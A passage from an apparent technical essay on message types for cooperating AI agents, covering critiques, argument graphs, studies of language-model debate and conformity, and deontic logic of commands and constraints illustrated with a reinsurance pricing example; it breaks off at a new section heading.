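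Two credible statements can also conflict. Farrell and Rabin describe a couple who want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other a prize fight. If one announces the opera while the other announces the fight, each statement passes both tests, but the couple still have no shared plan. The same would happen if Pricing and Capital sent different proposals in the same round. The simplest remedy is a protocol that gives one of them the right to propose first.

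### Three uses of a critique

Suppose Pricing proposes (6, 20). Capital's critique can take one of three forms.

| Capital's reply | Use | Joint actions left for Pricing to try |
|---|---|---|
| "No." | Refusal | 8 |
| "The buffer couldn't cover a loss of 20 million dollars." | Reason against | 3 |
| "Keep the rate, but make the share 10 percent." | Request for a specific change | 1 |

The refusal rules out only (6, 20). The reason also counts against every other joint action with a share of 20 or 30 percent. The request directly identifies (6, 10).

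The request gets the quickest result if Pricing can agree to it. If Pricing can't, it doesn't know what else would satisfy Capital. Knowing Capital's reason would let it look for another solution, such as finding a company to bear part of the loss. The reason can also be wrong, and Pricing can correct it only if Capital has stated it. Van Veenen and Prakken's *A Protocol for Arguing about Rejections in Negotiation* allows for this: an agent that rejects an offer can give its reason, and the other agent can dispute that reason as well as make a new offer.

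Parsons and colleagues use "critique" more broadly than Dong, to include remarks on which parts of a proposal an agent likes and even acceptance, which closes the negotiation. They treat a counter-proposal as a separate reply, although a request for a specific change comes close to being one. In Dong's system, a program that counts open critiques would overcount if it included acceptances. Dong's four types have no label for acceptance, so the program has to infer agreement from the absence of objections, which would make a crashed agent look like one that agrees.

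An argument against a proposal can either rebut it, by attacking its conclusion, or undercut it, by attacking a step in the reasoning that leads to that conclusion. "We should not take 20 percent" rebuts Pricing's proposal, while "your loss estimate is out of date" undercuts it and leaves open whether 20 percent is a good idea.

Parsons and colleagues give an example in which one home-improvement agent wants to hang a picture and asks another for a nail. The second agent objects that it needs the nail to hang a mirror. The first then proposes hanging the mirror with a screw and a screwdriver, which it is willing to hand over. The second agent no longer needs the nail, so its objection no longer applies and both agents get what they want.

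This works so smoothly only because the second agent believes whatever the first one tells it, including the new method for hanging mirrors. Capital should be harder to convince. But the example shows why an objector should give its reason. If the second agent had just said no, the first would not have known there was a mirror to hang.

### Weighing reasons with argument graphs

When agents answer each other's arguments, a program needs a way to work out which arguments are still acceptable. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) offers a simple method that ignores the content of the arguments and uses only a graph of which ones attack which. Each argument is a point, and an arrow from one argument to another means that the first attacks the second.

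Three arguments about (6, 20) will do as an example:

- **A:** We should take a 20 percent share at 6 percent, because it earns 1.2 million dollars.
- **B:** We shouldn't, because the buffer couldn't cover a loss of 20 million.
- **C:** Another company has agreed to pay half of any loss, so we would lose at most 10 million.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. Nothing attacks C.

A set of arguments defends an argument if the set attacks every one of its attackers. Write F(S) for all the arguments that the set S defends. To find what a cautious reasoner should accept, start with the empty set and apply F until nothing changes:

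1. F(∅) = {C}. The empty set can't attack anything, so it defends only arguments that have no attackers.
2. F({C}) = {A, C}. C attacks B, which is A's only attacker.
3. F({A, C}) = {A, C}. Nothing changes, so the calculation stops.

Dung calls the result the grounded extension. The program accepts A and C and rejects B, so Capital's objection has been answered. Without C, the calculation would have stopped at {B}, and the objection would have stood.

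If Capital extends B by denying that the other company ever agreed, B and C attack each other. Every argument then has an attacker, so F(∅) is empty and the program accepts nothing. Dung also defines a less cautious standard, the preferred extension, which is a largest possible set of arguments that don't attack one another and together defend all their members. Here there are two, {B} and {A, C}. The graph gives no basis for choosing between them, so the program should leave the critique open and have someone look for the agreement.

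The number of objections makes no difference in this method. If five agents repeat B, C defeats all five copies. This is useful when the agents run on the same language model and may share its mistakes. But the program doesn't check whether any argument is true, and someone has to decide which arguments attack which. The method also favours whoever speaks last, and Dung bases it on the old saying "The one who has the last word laughs best". If the protocol closes the discussion right after Pricing sends C, Pricing wins because Capital had no chance to reply.

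### When a critique is resolved

Dong's agents can't settle on a decision while any critique is unresolved, but the paper doesn't define "resolved". An agent could reasonably treat a critique as resolved in at least three situations, and the status of the objection is different in each.

| Outcome | Example | Who brings it about | What happens to the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn | Capital finds that it misread the accounts | The objector | Nobody maintains it any longer |
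| Answered | Pricing cuts the share to 10 percent, or proves that another company will pay half | The proposer | The new terms or the reply meet it |
| Overruled | A manager accepts the risk | Someone with authority over the decision | It may still be correct |

Software can verify a withdrawal by checking that the objector sent it. Verifying an answer is harder, because somebody has to judge whether it is good enough. If only Capital can judge, it can hold up the contract indefinitely, and if only Pricing can, it may declare every objection answered. The argument graph could be a neutral test, as long as both agents accept how the program has drawn the arrows.

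An overruled critique needs a record of who overruled it and why. If the storm comes and the buffer runs out, an investigator will want to know that Capital warned about it. A fourth possibility is that Pricing withdraws the proposal. The critique then no longer applies, but it should apply again if Pricing repeats the proposal.

*Auditable Public Artifacts for Model-Independent Deliberation* (Mashayekhi, August 2026) proposes rules for such records. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper in the format that the Internet Engineering Task Force uses for proposed standards. Under these rules, agents publish seven kinds of record: claims, evidence, objections, revisions, decisions, failures and terminations. They can't alter a record after publishing it, only add a new one that refers to it.

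An agent that raises an objection must identify what it objects to and state whether the objection is blocking. A decision with a blocking objection stays open until someone publishes how they have dealt with the objection. Every decision includes a list of how each objection was handled and a list of open issues. Agents may vote, but a majority can't override a blocking objection. If the discussion ends in deadlock, the relevant open objections must stay on the record.

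This would handle an overruled critique better than a simple counter, since the objection remains visible beside the decision. But the draft doesn't list acceptable outcomes or settle who may overrule whom, and any agent can mark any objection as blocking. The draft is also unclear about whether a decision can be final while it lists an unresolved blocking objection. The definition of "blocking" suggests that it can't, but the rule for final decisions only forbids leaving such an objection out.

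The software can also miss objections because it starts from the decision and follows references back to earlier records. An objection refers to the earlier claim it disputes, but the claim doesn't refer to the objection. Taken literally, the rule lets a decision cite Pricing's claim, ignore Capital's objection to it and still pass the check. The software should search the whole log for objections to anything the decision relies on.

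Mashayekhi has tested the scheme only lightly. One discussion between different models ran for twelve rounds, and a stress test stopped in round two. The published tests cover only one implementation, and Mashayekhi acknowledges that they prove nothing about accuracy or security.

### Does Dong's division hold?

Dong classes proposals as messages that change beliefs and critiques as normative signals, but each type does some of the other's work.

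Capital learns from Pricing's proposal that an offer is open, and perhaps that the hazard is high. On the commitment account, the proposal also binds Pricing to its rate if Capital takes the share. Proposals therefore have normative effects too, unless the protocol treats all of them as tentative suggestions.

A critique can be as informative as a state report. When Capital objects that the buffer is thin, Pricing can delete the two worlds where it is ample. A bare "no" to a 20 percent share deletes the same two worlds if all the agents know that Capital refuses that share exactly when the buffer is thin.

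A critique's normative effect, by contrast, comes from the protocol. Capital's "no" blocks the contract only because of a rule that nobody may sign while a critique is open. Without that rule, the "no" would only inform Pricing of Capital's objection.

The division still describes what each type is mainly for, but it would mislead a programmer who took it to mean that a proposal needs no entry in the record of commitments, or that a critique needs none in the record of facts. The software should check every message for effects on both records.

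### Do critiques help language models?

Critiques should improve decisions if agents accept the good ones and reject the bad ones. Researchers have mostly studied this through debates, in which several language-model agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. In revising, an agent may correct a mistake or abandon a right answer.

The agent may also have changed its answer without any help. Hao, Wu and colleagues controlled for this in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026). Five GPT-4o agents answered multiple-choice exam questions separately. On the 1,040 questions where they disagreed, each agent answered again under three conditions: thinking alone, seeing the others' answers, and seeing those answers with their reasoning. Agents changed 37 percent of their answers when thinking alone.

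To isolate the effect of the other agents, the researchers looked at the 3,277 cases in which an agent had kept its answer when alone. In 29 percent of these, the agent switched to another agent's answer after seeing the others' answers without their reasons. The table also includes the smaller group in which an agent kept its answer until it saw the reasoning.

| What prompted the switch | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
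|---|---|---|---|
| The others' answers | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| The others' reasoning, after their answers alone had failed | 146 | 166 | 175 |

Reasoning that persuaded an agent was thus slightly more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one. Individual agents were still more accurate on the disputed questions when they saw full reasoning (45.9 percent) than when they reconsidered alone (42.2 percent). But the group's majority vote over all 4,900 questions was right 77.35 percent of the time under both conditions. Reading the reasoning corrected 107 group answers but made another 107 wrong, and it used 57 percent more text.

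The agents were also strongly influenced by how many others supported an answer, which an argument graph ignores. Hao and colleagues showed an agent four other answers and varied how many were correct. With none correct, the agent was right 5.6 percent of the time. One correct answer raised this to only 14 percent, while two raised it to 61 percent and three to 89 percent. A single agent with a valid objection may therefore have little influence against three that share a mistake.

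Other studies have measured how often agents abandon a correct answer. *SLMJury* (2026) had three copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, judge answers in a debate that included a critique step. When the three disagreed at first, wrong arguments swayed the correct agent in 35 to 40 percent of cases. Accuracy fell only from 87.8 to 87.0 percent, because debates ended as soon as all three agreed. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), agents running on the model Ministral abandoned 70 percent of their correct answers to a set of hard arithmetic problems after reading the others' reasoning. These agents also agreed with one another less than agents that had revised alone, so they weren't simply joining a majority. The paper suggests that the longer prompt itself can disrupt a model's reasoning.

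Telling agents to care about being right doesn't seem to solve this. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) tested a prompt that promised a payoff for each correct answer, and agents still switched from right to wrong about as often as before, and in many cases more often. Hao and colleagues tried an intervention that made agents less likely to switch, regardless of which answer was correct. It reduced both good and bad changes, with no detectable gain in accuracy. According to *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), debates succeed mainly when agents are willing to overturn a wrong majority, and the models it tested differed clearly in how well they did so.

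In many of these debates, agents read one another's answers but don't have to point out specific mistakes. In *Beyond Answer Sharing*, Bao, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of adding that step. Four copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B debated for five rounds. In one version, each agent wrote to each of the others before they revised their answers, and could support the other's reasoning, rebut it, refine it or ask a question. The table gives the accuracy of the group's final vote.

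| Questions | Sharing answers | With individual advice |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 29.6% | 34.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | 52.9% | 56.7% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.5% | 78.0% |

This is the best evidence here that critiques aimed at a particular agent can help. But the advice adds 48 messages per question to the 20 answers, because each of the four agents writes to the three others before each of four revisions. The comparison in the table doesn't correct for this, although Bao and colleagues report that further tests that controlled for the number of model calls also favoured the advice. The advice included support as well as objections, so the gain may come partly from agents encouraging one another to keep right answers.

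All these experiments used small or fairly old models, so the capitulation figures may not carry over to the strongest current models. The rates also varied widely. In Hao and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12 percent of its answers when reasoning alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74 percent.

The debates also differ from the reinsurance task because every agent in a debate has the same question in front of it, so an agent that thinks for longer can sometimes find the mistake without a critique. Pricing can't work out the size of the buffer by thinking, because only Capital has the accounts. In experiments with agents that predate language models, Karunatillake, Jennings and colleagues (2009) found that agents with imperfect knowledge did better when they could argue, and that arguing early in a negotiation was more efficient than arguing late. This favours letting Capital object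 and give its reason as soon as Pricing makes its first offer.

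## Constraints as messages that change what is permitted

A critique holds up one proposal until somebody resolves it. A constraint applies to every proposal, including those that no agent has made yet. Suppose the reinsurer's regulator lays down this rule for coastal contracts:

> If the hazard is high and the buffer is thin, the share may not exceed 10 × (rate − 3), with both the share and the rate in percent.

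The share is then limited to 10 percent at a rate of 4 percent, 20 percent at 5 percent, and 30 percent at 6 percent. Because the hazard is in fact high and the buffer is thin, the rule forbids three of the nine joint actions.

| | Share 10% | Share 20% | Share 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rate 4%** | permitted | forbidden | forbidden |
| **Rate 5%** | permitted | permitted | forbidden |
| **Rate 6%** | permitted | permitted | permitted |

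### Obligation, permission and prohibition

Logicians usually define norms in terms of an agent's acceptable worlds, the possible worlds in which it meets all its obligations. For now, the worlds are the nine possible contracts, six of which are acceptable.

| Status of φ for agent i | Notation | φ is true in | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | Oᵢφ | every acceptable world | If the rate is 4 percent, the share is 10 percent |
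| Permitted | Pᵢφ | at least one acceptable world | The share is 30 percent |
| Forbidden | Fᵢφ | no acceptable world | The rate is 5 percent and the share is 30 percent |

An action is forbidden exactly when not doing it is obligatory, and permitted exactly when it isn't forbidden. It is therefore permitted whenever no rule forbids it, even if nobody has given permission.

Two values can each be permitted but forbidden together. A rate of 4 percent is permitted with a share of 10 percent, and a share of 30 percent is permitted with a rate of 6 percent, but a rate of 4 percent with a share of 30 percent is forbidden. If Pricing checked only its rate and Capital only its share, both checks could succeed and the contract could still break the rule.

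Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, avoid this problem by attaching norms to joint actions. For each state of the world, a norm lists the joint actions it disallows, and it must leave the agents at least one that is allowed. The regulator's norm disallows three joint actions when the hazard is high and the buffer is thin, and none in the other three cases.

### Laying down a rule and reporting one

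The message "The share may not exceed 20 percent" can create a limit when the regulator sends it. If Capital sends it to Pricing, quoting the regulator, it only informs Pricing of a limit that already exists.

| | The regulator lays down the limit | Capital reports the limit |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Which joint actions are permitted | What Pricing knows about which are permitted |
| If there was no such limit before | There is one now | The report is false, and a 30 percent share is still permitted |
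| What the sender needs | Authority over the contract | Knowledge of the rule |
| A suitable challenge | "You have no power to set that limit" | "The regulator never set that limit" |

Public announcement logic can handle Capital's report. If Pricing doesn't know whether the limit exists, it starts with eight possible worlds instead of four, and the report deletes the four without the limit. The same method fails for the regulator's message. The limit doesn't exist in the actual world until the regulator sends the message, so treating the message as an announcement would delete the actual world.

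A single message can both create the new limit and make it common knowledge, if the regulator sends it to all three agents at once and they can all see that everyone received it. If the regulator only files the limit in its own archive, the agents may be bound by a rule that none of them has heard of.

Dong's Constraint label covers both acts. A designer could split the label in two, or require every constraint to name the authority behind it and, if it reports an existing rule, to include a reference the receiver can look up. Otherwise an agent could present its own preference as a rule by writing "may not".

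### How a command cuts links

Tomoyuki Yamada's *Acts of Commanding and Changing Obligations* (2007) describes precisely what happens when somebody lays down a norm. In its example, you are reading an article in a hot office. You could open the window, turn on the air conditioner or ignore the heat. Then your boss commands you to open the window.

The model has possible worlds and two kinds of link between them. Possibility links lead from a world to the alternatives that could have been the case. Acceptability links belong to a particular agent and lead to the worlds that are compatible with its obligations. Every acceptability link is also a possibility link, so only possible things can be permitted. The command then works as follows:

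1. Before the command, your acceptability links lead to worlds of all three kinds. Opening the window is neither obligatory nor forbidden.
2. The command cuts your acceptability links to every world where the window stays closed.
3. Your remaining acceptability links all lead to worlds where the window is open, so opening it is now obligatory.
4. The possibility links still lead to all three kinds of world. You can still turn on the air conditioner instead, but you would be breaking an obligation.

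Yamada writes !ᵢφ for a command to agent i to see to it that φ, and [!ᵢφ]ψ for "after the command, ψ holds". If Rᵢ is the set of i's acceptability links in the model M, the command replaces it with

{(x, y) in Rᵢ : M, y ⊨ φ}

Agent i keeps only the links that end in a world where φ was true before the command. The worlds, the facts in them, the possibility links and the other agents' links stay the same. Yamada calls the system eliminative command logic because commands only eliminate links.

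A command changes what is permitted whether or not the addressee obeys it or even intends to. As Yamada points out, if refusing a command to open a window made the command void, the refusal would not be disobedience. Software can therefore record a constraint as soon as a proper authority issues it, without waiting for the agents to accept it.

In the contract example, combining each of the four possible worlds with each of the nine joint actions gives 36 worlds. The agents choose the terms but not the storms or the accounts, so each world links only to the nine with the same hazard and buffer, which makes 324 links. The regulator's command removes three links from each of the nine worlds where the hazard is high and the buffer thin, or 27 in total, leaving 297. In the other 27 worlds, all nine joint actions remain permitted.

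An odd side effect of this model is that anything the agents can't change counts as obligatory. When the hazard is high, for example, it is high in every acceptable world, so by the definition it "ought" to be high. The definition is informative only about things the agents can choose.

### Commands beside announcements

Yamada modelled the logic on public announcement logic, and the two are easy to compare.

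| | Public announcement of φ | Command to i to see to it that φ |
|---|---|---|
| What an agent's links lead to | Worlds it can't tell apart from the current one | Worlds compatible with its obligations |
| Must φ already be true? | Yes | No |
| What the message removes | All worlds where φ is false | Agent i's links to worlds where φ is false |
| Agents affected | Everyone | Only i |
| Plain facts in the remaining worlds | Unchanged | Unchanged |
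| Usual result | Everyone knows φ | φ is obligatory for i |
| Main law | [φ]Kᵢψ ↔ (φ → Kᵢ[φ]ψ) | [!ᵢφ]Oᵢψ ↔ Oᵢ(φ → [!ᵢφ]ψ) |

The laws differ in where they put the condition "φ →". An agent can truthfully announce φ only when φ is true, so the condition comes first in the first law. A boss can command you to open a window that is closed, so the second law instead puts "φ →" after Oᵢ, where it picks out the links that remain after the command. As with announcements, a program can use the laws to translate any sentence about commands into one about the obligations that hold now.

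The fourth row of the table matters for joint actions. If a colleague in the hot office turns on the air conditioner just after the boss's command, this may defeat the purpose of opening the window, but the colleague has broken no obligation because the command was addressed only to you. The same problem could arise in the contract if the regulator addresses its rule only to Capital. Capital might take a 30 percent share while the rate is 6 percent, and Pricing might then cut the rate to 4 percent. This would put Capital in breach through no fault of its own, while Pricing would have broken no rule. A constraint on a joint action should therefore bind every agent that chooses part of it. Each of Yamada's commands has a single addressee, so the calculation above treated the whole reinsurer as one agent.

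### When a command doesn't create its obligation

Yamada proves that [!ᵢφ]Oᵢφ is always true if φ does not involve i's own obligations or permissions. This is called the CUGO principle, short for "commands usually generate obligations".

The exceptions are commands about what is permitted. Suppose agent i has only two acceptability links, one from world s to world t and one from t to u, and q is true only at u. At t, q is permitted, because the link from t leads to a world where q is true. At u, nothing is permitted, because no links leave it. Now somebody at s commands i to see to it that q is permitted. The command keeps the link from s to t, since q is permitted at t, and cuts the link from t to u, since q isn't permitted at u. Without the link to u, q is no longer permitted at t. Since s still leads to t, the command has failed to make its content obligatory. Similarly, announcing a report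 such as "the buffer is thin and you do not know it" can make the report false.

Constraints should describe actions and outcomes without mentioning what is permitted. Yamada proves that two such commands to the same agent have the same effect in either order, and the same effect as one command that joins their contents with "and". Repeating a command changes nothing. Agents can therefore receive these constraints late, twice or in the wrong order and still end up with the same permitted set.

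The principle also assumes that the command succeeds, which requires a sender with authority. Yamada examines only what a successful command achieves and deliberately leaves the question of who has authority to others. In software, the list of roles that may send constraints has to specify who has that authority.

### Rules that an agent doesn't know apply

Even if all three agents know the regulator's rule, they still need to find out whether its condition holds, which none of them knows at first.

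| Does the agent know that the limit applies? | At the start | After Hazard reports a high hazard | After Capital also reports a thin buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | No | No | Yes |
| Capital | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pricing | No | No | Yes |

Pricing needs both reports. If Capital's report goes missing, Pricing cannot rule out that the buffer is ample and (4, 30) is permitted, even though (4, 30) was forbidden all along.

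Whether Pricing has broken an obligation by setting a rate of 4 percent for a share of 30 may depend on what it knew. *The logic of knowledge based obligation* (Pacuit, Parikh and Cogan, 2006) develops the idea that many obligations depend on what an agent knows. Kwong (2010), in slides on the paper, summarises its example of Uma, a physician whose neighbour is ill. Uma has no obligation to treat him until his daughter comes to her house and tells her about the illness. On this view, a state report can create an obligation without laying down a rule. *How Knowledge Triggers Obligation* (Grossi, Kooi and colleagues, 2021) later presented a logic for following such changes from one message to the next.

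Pacuit and his co-authors also apply the idea to the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese, which 38 neighbours were said to have watched from their windows without acting. (Later investigations found that number greatly exaggerated.) On this analysis, the group had an obligation to act, but no individual neighbour did, not even a default obligation based on what they justifiably believed. The reinsurance agents start in a similar position, since Hazard and Capital must combine what they know to work out that the limit applies. If obligations depend on individual knowledge, the agents could sign a forbidden contract without any of them doing wrong.

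Another approach is to say that the obligation exists regardless and ask whether ignorance excuses the agent that breaks it. *Ignorance as an excuse, formally* (Kubyshkina, Pereira and Petrolo, 2025) takes this approach, following the philosopher Rik Peels. In Peels's example, a father gives his daughter a piece of chocolate that a stranger has poisoned. He isn't to blame if he had no reason to suspect it, but he is partly to blame if he had heard on the news that someone was poisoning chocolate in the neighbourhood, even though he still didn't know this piece was poisoned.

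| What Pricing thinks about the thin buffer | Peels's term | Excuse |
|---|---|---|
| It believes the buffer is ample | Disbelieving ignorance | Full |
| It has never considered the question | Deep ignorance | Full |
| It has considered the question and has no view | Suspending ignorance | Partial at most |

The Pricing agent in the four-world model is in the last row because it considers a thin buffer possible. Another reason its excuse is weak is that it could have set the rate at 6 percent, at which the regulator permits every share.

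Kubyshkina and colleagues also model how a message can end an excuse. Their update adds a world in which the news is true, instead of deleting worlds, so the father now has to take poisoned chocolate into account. This works even if the news is false, as long as it doesn't contradict something true that he is already aware of. A message that the buffer *may* be thin would therefore end Pricing's full excuse, though Pricing wouldn't yet know that the limit applies.

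The excuse approach fits the regulator's rule better. The rule exists to keep the reinsurer solvent, and a 30 percent share at 4 percent is equally dangerous whether or not Pricing had received Capital's report about the buffer. The software should record a breach in either case. To find the cause, the engineers should look at message delivery if Pricing never received the report, and at Pricing itself if it did.

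A designer might also want to require Pricing to find out whether the buffer is thin. Van Benthem and Liu's *Deontic Logic and Preference Change* distinguishes knowing one's duty from having a duty to know. A duty to know needs careful wording because of a paradox that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Epistemic Obligation* traces to Lennart Åqvist. Suppose a guard ought to know that the bank is being robbed. In standard logics of obligation, this means that the guard knows it in every acceptable world. Nobody can know something false, so the bank is being robbed in all those worlds, and it follows that the bank ought to be robbed. "Pricing must know that the buffer is thin" likewise implies that the buffer ought to be thin. "Pricing must find out whether the buffer is thin" doesn't imply this, because Pricing can comply whichever answer is true.

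### Conflicting commands from two authorities

Suppose the regulator caps the share at 10 percent and the reinsurer's head office demands at least 20. The first command cuts the links to every contract with a larger share, and the second cuts the remaining links. This leaves no acceptable worlds, a situation Yamada calls a dead end. Every sentence is then vacuously true in all acceptable worlds, so taking 10 percent is obligatory, taking 30 percent is also obligatory, and nothing is permitted.

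Yamada's *Logical Dynamics of Commands and Obligations* solves part of the problem by keeping separate links for each authority. In its example, a person's boss commands them to attend a conference in São Paulo, and their political guru commands them to attend a demonstration in Tokyo on the same day. Each authority's links still lead to acceptable worlds, but no world is acceptable to both. This dilemma is more informative than a dead end because the person can see what each authority wants and choose which to disobey. If one authority contradicts itself, however, its own links still reach a dead end.

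In the contract example, the regulator would accept (4, 10), (5, 10) and (6, 10), while head office would accept the other six. Yamada's logic has no rule for choosing between the two, so the designer has to supply one, such as "the regulator comes before head office".

The São Paulo case also shows that two commands can conflict without contradicting each other, because a fast enough aircraft would make it possible to obey both. Suppose head office asks for at least 1 million dollars in premium instead of a larger share. With a 10 percent share, the reinsurer earns at most 600,000 dollars at the highest rate of 6 percent, so it could obey both commands only if it could charge a rate of 10 percent. A program that compares the wording of the two constraints would miss this conflict, but one that lists the joint actions each constraint permits would find no action on both lists. It should run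 this check whenever a constraint arrives and tell both authorities if no permitted action remains.

### Lifting a constraint

Commands that only cut links can't give permission. Yamada proves that if something is permitted after a command to bring it about, it was permitted before.

A soldier waiting for the order to fire seems to be a counterexample, because firing was forbidden before the captain's order and is both permitted and obligatory after it. Yamada replies that the soldier was only forbidden to fire *without* an order. Firing on the captain's order was acceptable all along, so the order doesn't need to restore any links.

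That reply doesn't help when an authority really changes its mind. Suppose the regulator raises its cap on the share from 10 to 20 percent. If the software treats the new cap as one more command, the limit stays at 10 percent, because the old cap has already removed every larger share and the new one cuts nothing. Restoring all the links that the old cap cut would also be wrong. If head office has its own cap of 20 percent, a share of 30 percent should stay forbidden even if the regulator withdraws its cap.

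Yamada suggests keeping a record of the commands and working out the result as if the cancelled one had never been issued. The 2007 paper offers this only as an idea that may or may not prove fruitful. Yamada (2010), in *Scorekeeping and Dynamic Logics of Speech Acts*, applies it to assertions and concessions that a speaker takes back. For constraints, the software would start with all nine joint actions and apply every constraint still in force:

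| Constraints in force | Permitted shares |
|---|---|
| Head office's cap of 20, regulator's cap of 10 | 10 |
| Head office's cap of 20 | 10 and 20 |
| None | 10, 20 and 30 |

The permitted set alone isn't enough to determine what will be permitted after a constraint is lifted. The regulator's cap of 10 gives the same permitted set with or without head office's cap, but the two cases differ once the regulator lifts its cap. Van Benthem and Liu similarly note that repealing a law has no obvious counterpart in a model that contains only the worlds and their order.

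Each constraint therefore needs an identifier, and a message that lifts a constraint must include its identifier. Without identifiers, an accidental duplicate of the regulator's cap could stay in force after the regulator had lifted the original. The software also has to check that the sender is allowed to lift the constraint, which would normally require the sender to be the issuing authority or a higher one.

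Some constraints should apply only at certain times. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a producer can serve one customer at a time and two customers keep requesting service. A fixed rule can forbid serving the first, forbid serving the second, or forbid neither. The first two rules shut one customer out, and the third lets the producer neglect one forever. Requiring the producer to alternate between them solves this, but the system then has to remember whose turn it is, because the same requests call for different actions at different times. Allowing rules to change also makes it harder to work out whether any set of them will achieve a given goal. The problem is NP-complete for fixed rules but EXPTIME-complete for changing ones, which means that the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the system.

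### Rules for after a violation

Some rules apply only when an agent breaks another rule. In the standard example, which Van Benthem and Liu take from James Forrester, a legal system has two laws: Smith must not murder Jones, and if Smith does murder Jones, Smith must do it gently.

Cutting links can't represent the second law. Once the first law has removed all the worlds with a murder, the second removes no more and so changes nothing. "If Smith murders Jones, Smith does it gently" is already true in every acceptable world, but so is "if Smith murders Jones, Smith does it violently", because no murder takes place in any of them.

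Van Benthem and Liu instead rank worlds without a murder first, then those with a gentle murder, then those with a violent one. They define "φ is obligatory given ψ" to mean that φ is true in the best worlds where ψ is true. The best worlds with a murder are those with a gentle one, so the second law now has the right effect.

The regulator might similarly require the reinsurer to buy cover for any part of its share above the limit. Suppose the reinsurer has signed (4, 30), which is 20 million dollars over.

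| Rank | Situation | Still possible after signing (4, 30)? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The share is within the limit | No |
| 2 | The share is over the limit, and the reinsurer buys cover for the excess | Yes |
| 3 | The share is over the limit, and the reinsurer buys no cover | Yes |

With links alone, no acceptable world is still within reach, so the agents would have no guidance at the moment they most need it. With the ranking, they can see that they should buy the cover. (A penalty for the breach is a different matter, since it gives the agents a reason to comply in the first place.)

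### Soft limits

Head office may also have wishes that it would give up if necessary, such as keeping the share to 20 percent or earning at least 1 million dollars in premium. Treating these as constraints would forbid contracts that head office could live with. Van Benthem and Liu put such criteria in order of importance and compare two options by the first criterion on which they differ. Applied to the six contracts that the regulator permits, this gives:

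| Contracts | Share at most 20%? | Premium at least $1 million? | Rank if the share matters more | Rank if the premium matters more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 20), (6, 20) | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| (4, 10), (5, 10), (6, 10) | Yes | No | 2 | 3 |
| (6, 30) | No | Yes | 3 | 2 |

The order of the criteria makes no difference while a 20 percent share is available. If another company takes part of the contract and only 10 percent is left, the agents have to accept the lower premium under either order. But if the client offers a choice between 10 and 30 percent, they should take 10 percent under the first order and 30 percent under the second.

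Huang and colleagues suggest instead giving each joint action a cost for each agent. Costs allow trade-offs that a strict order of criteria rules out. For example, a large enough premium could make up for a share slightly over 20 percent. Somebody has to choose the costs, and Huang and colleagues leave the details to future work.

Van Benthem and Liu also treat commands as changes to a ranking, provided the agent accepts the order as legitimate and changes its evaluation accordingly. In the 2010 lecture, Yamada objects that this confuses what a command does with whether it persuades anyone. An agent can have an obligation and still prefer to do something else. The software should therefore separate the regulator's limits from the agents' own preferences, even if it stores both as rankings.

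Using cuts for hard limits also helps when every available contract is illegal. A ranking would still put one of them at the top, and a program that picks the best would sign it. If the program cuts the forbidden contracts before ranking, it will find nothing to sign and can ask a person what to do.

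## How an exchange of messages reaches a permitted joint action

Even if Pricing and Capital both know which joint actions are permitted, they still have to agree on one. The regulator's rule permits six when the hazard is high and the buffer is thin. Dong argues that rounds of proposals, critiques and constraints lead agents to a permitted joint action that no agent could improve alone. The argument has gaps, and an algorithm from the 1990s shows how to close some of them.

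### Dong's decision model

Dong's full model also covers storm simulators and what each agent can observe. These are the parts that matter for reaching agreement:

| Part | Meaning | In the reinsurance example |
|---|---|---|
| States | The ways the world can be | Four combinations of hazard and buffer |
| Joint actions | One choice from each agent that has one | Nine pairs of a rate and a share |
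| Communication graph | Who may send messages to whom | Every agent may write to the other two |
| Permitted set | The pairs of a state and a joint action that the rules allow | 33 of the 36 pairs |
| Score | One number for each state and joint action, shared by all agents | For example, the premium |

An episode, such as the pricing of one contract, runs for one or more rounds of messages. It ends in what Dong calls an operational equilibrium if it meets three conditions:

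- Feasibility: every joint action the agents take is permitted.
- Consistency: no critique is open, and the active proposals don't clash.
- Stability: given the agents' beliefs and the communication graph, no agent can raise the score by changing only its own choice, unless the change is forbidden.

Feasibility applies only to actions, so an agent may propose a forbidden contract as long as nobody signs it. Stability only considers changes by one agent at a time, so it is weaker than it may sound. Suppose head office wants a large share of the market at rates that won't drive clients away. It gives 2 points for every 10 percent of market share and deducts 1 point for every percentage point the rate is above 4 percent.

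| | Share 10% | Share 20% | Share 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rate 4%** | 2 | forbidden | forbidden |
| **Rate 5%** | 1 | 3 | forbidden |
| **Rate 6%** | 0 | 2 | 4 |

At (4, 10), Pricing would lose a point by raising the rate, and Capital isn't permitted to raise the share, so the pair is stable even though the agents could double their score by moving together to (6, 30). The pairs (5, 20) and (6, 30) are also stable. Dong doesn't claim that an equilibrium is unique or the best available.

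### From a forbidden proposal to an agreement

Suppose all three agents know the regulator's rule, but Pricing does not yet know the hazard or the buffer. Head office has also told Capital that it would like to keep the share to 20 percent when the buffer is thin. The talks could go as follows:

1. Pricing proposes (4, 30). This is a reasonable opening, because (4, 30) is permitted in three of the four possible worlds. In the same round, Hazard reports that the hazard is high.
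2. Capital now knows that the regulator's limit applies. It reports the thin buffer and sends a constraint saying that the share may not exceed 10 × (rate − 3). It also sends a critique, asking for a share of at most 20 percent.
3. The constraint leaves six pairs, and the critique counts against one of them, (6, 30). Pricing wants the largest remaining share at the lowest rate that goes with it, so it proposes (5, 20).
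4. Capital has no further objection, and the agents sign.

If the communication graph had no link from Capital to Pricing, Pricing would never receive the constraint, and (4, 30) would remain an option.

### Moving to the nearest permitted pair

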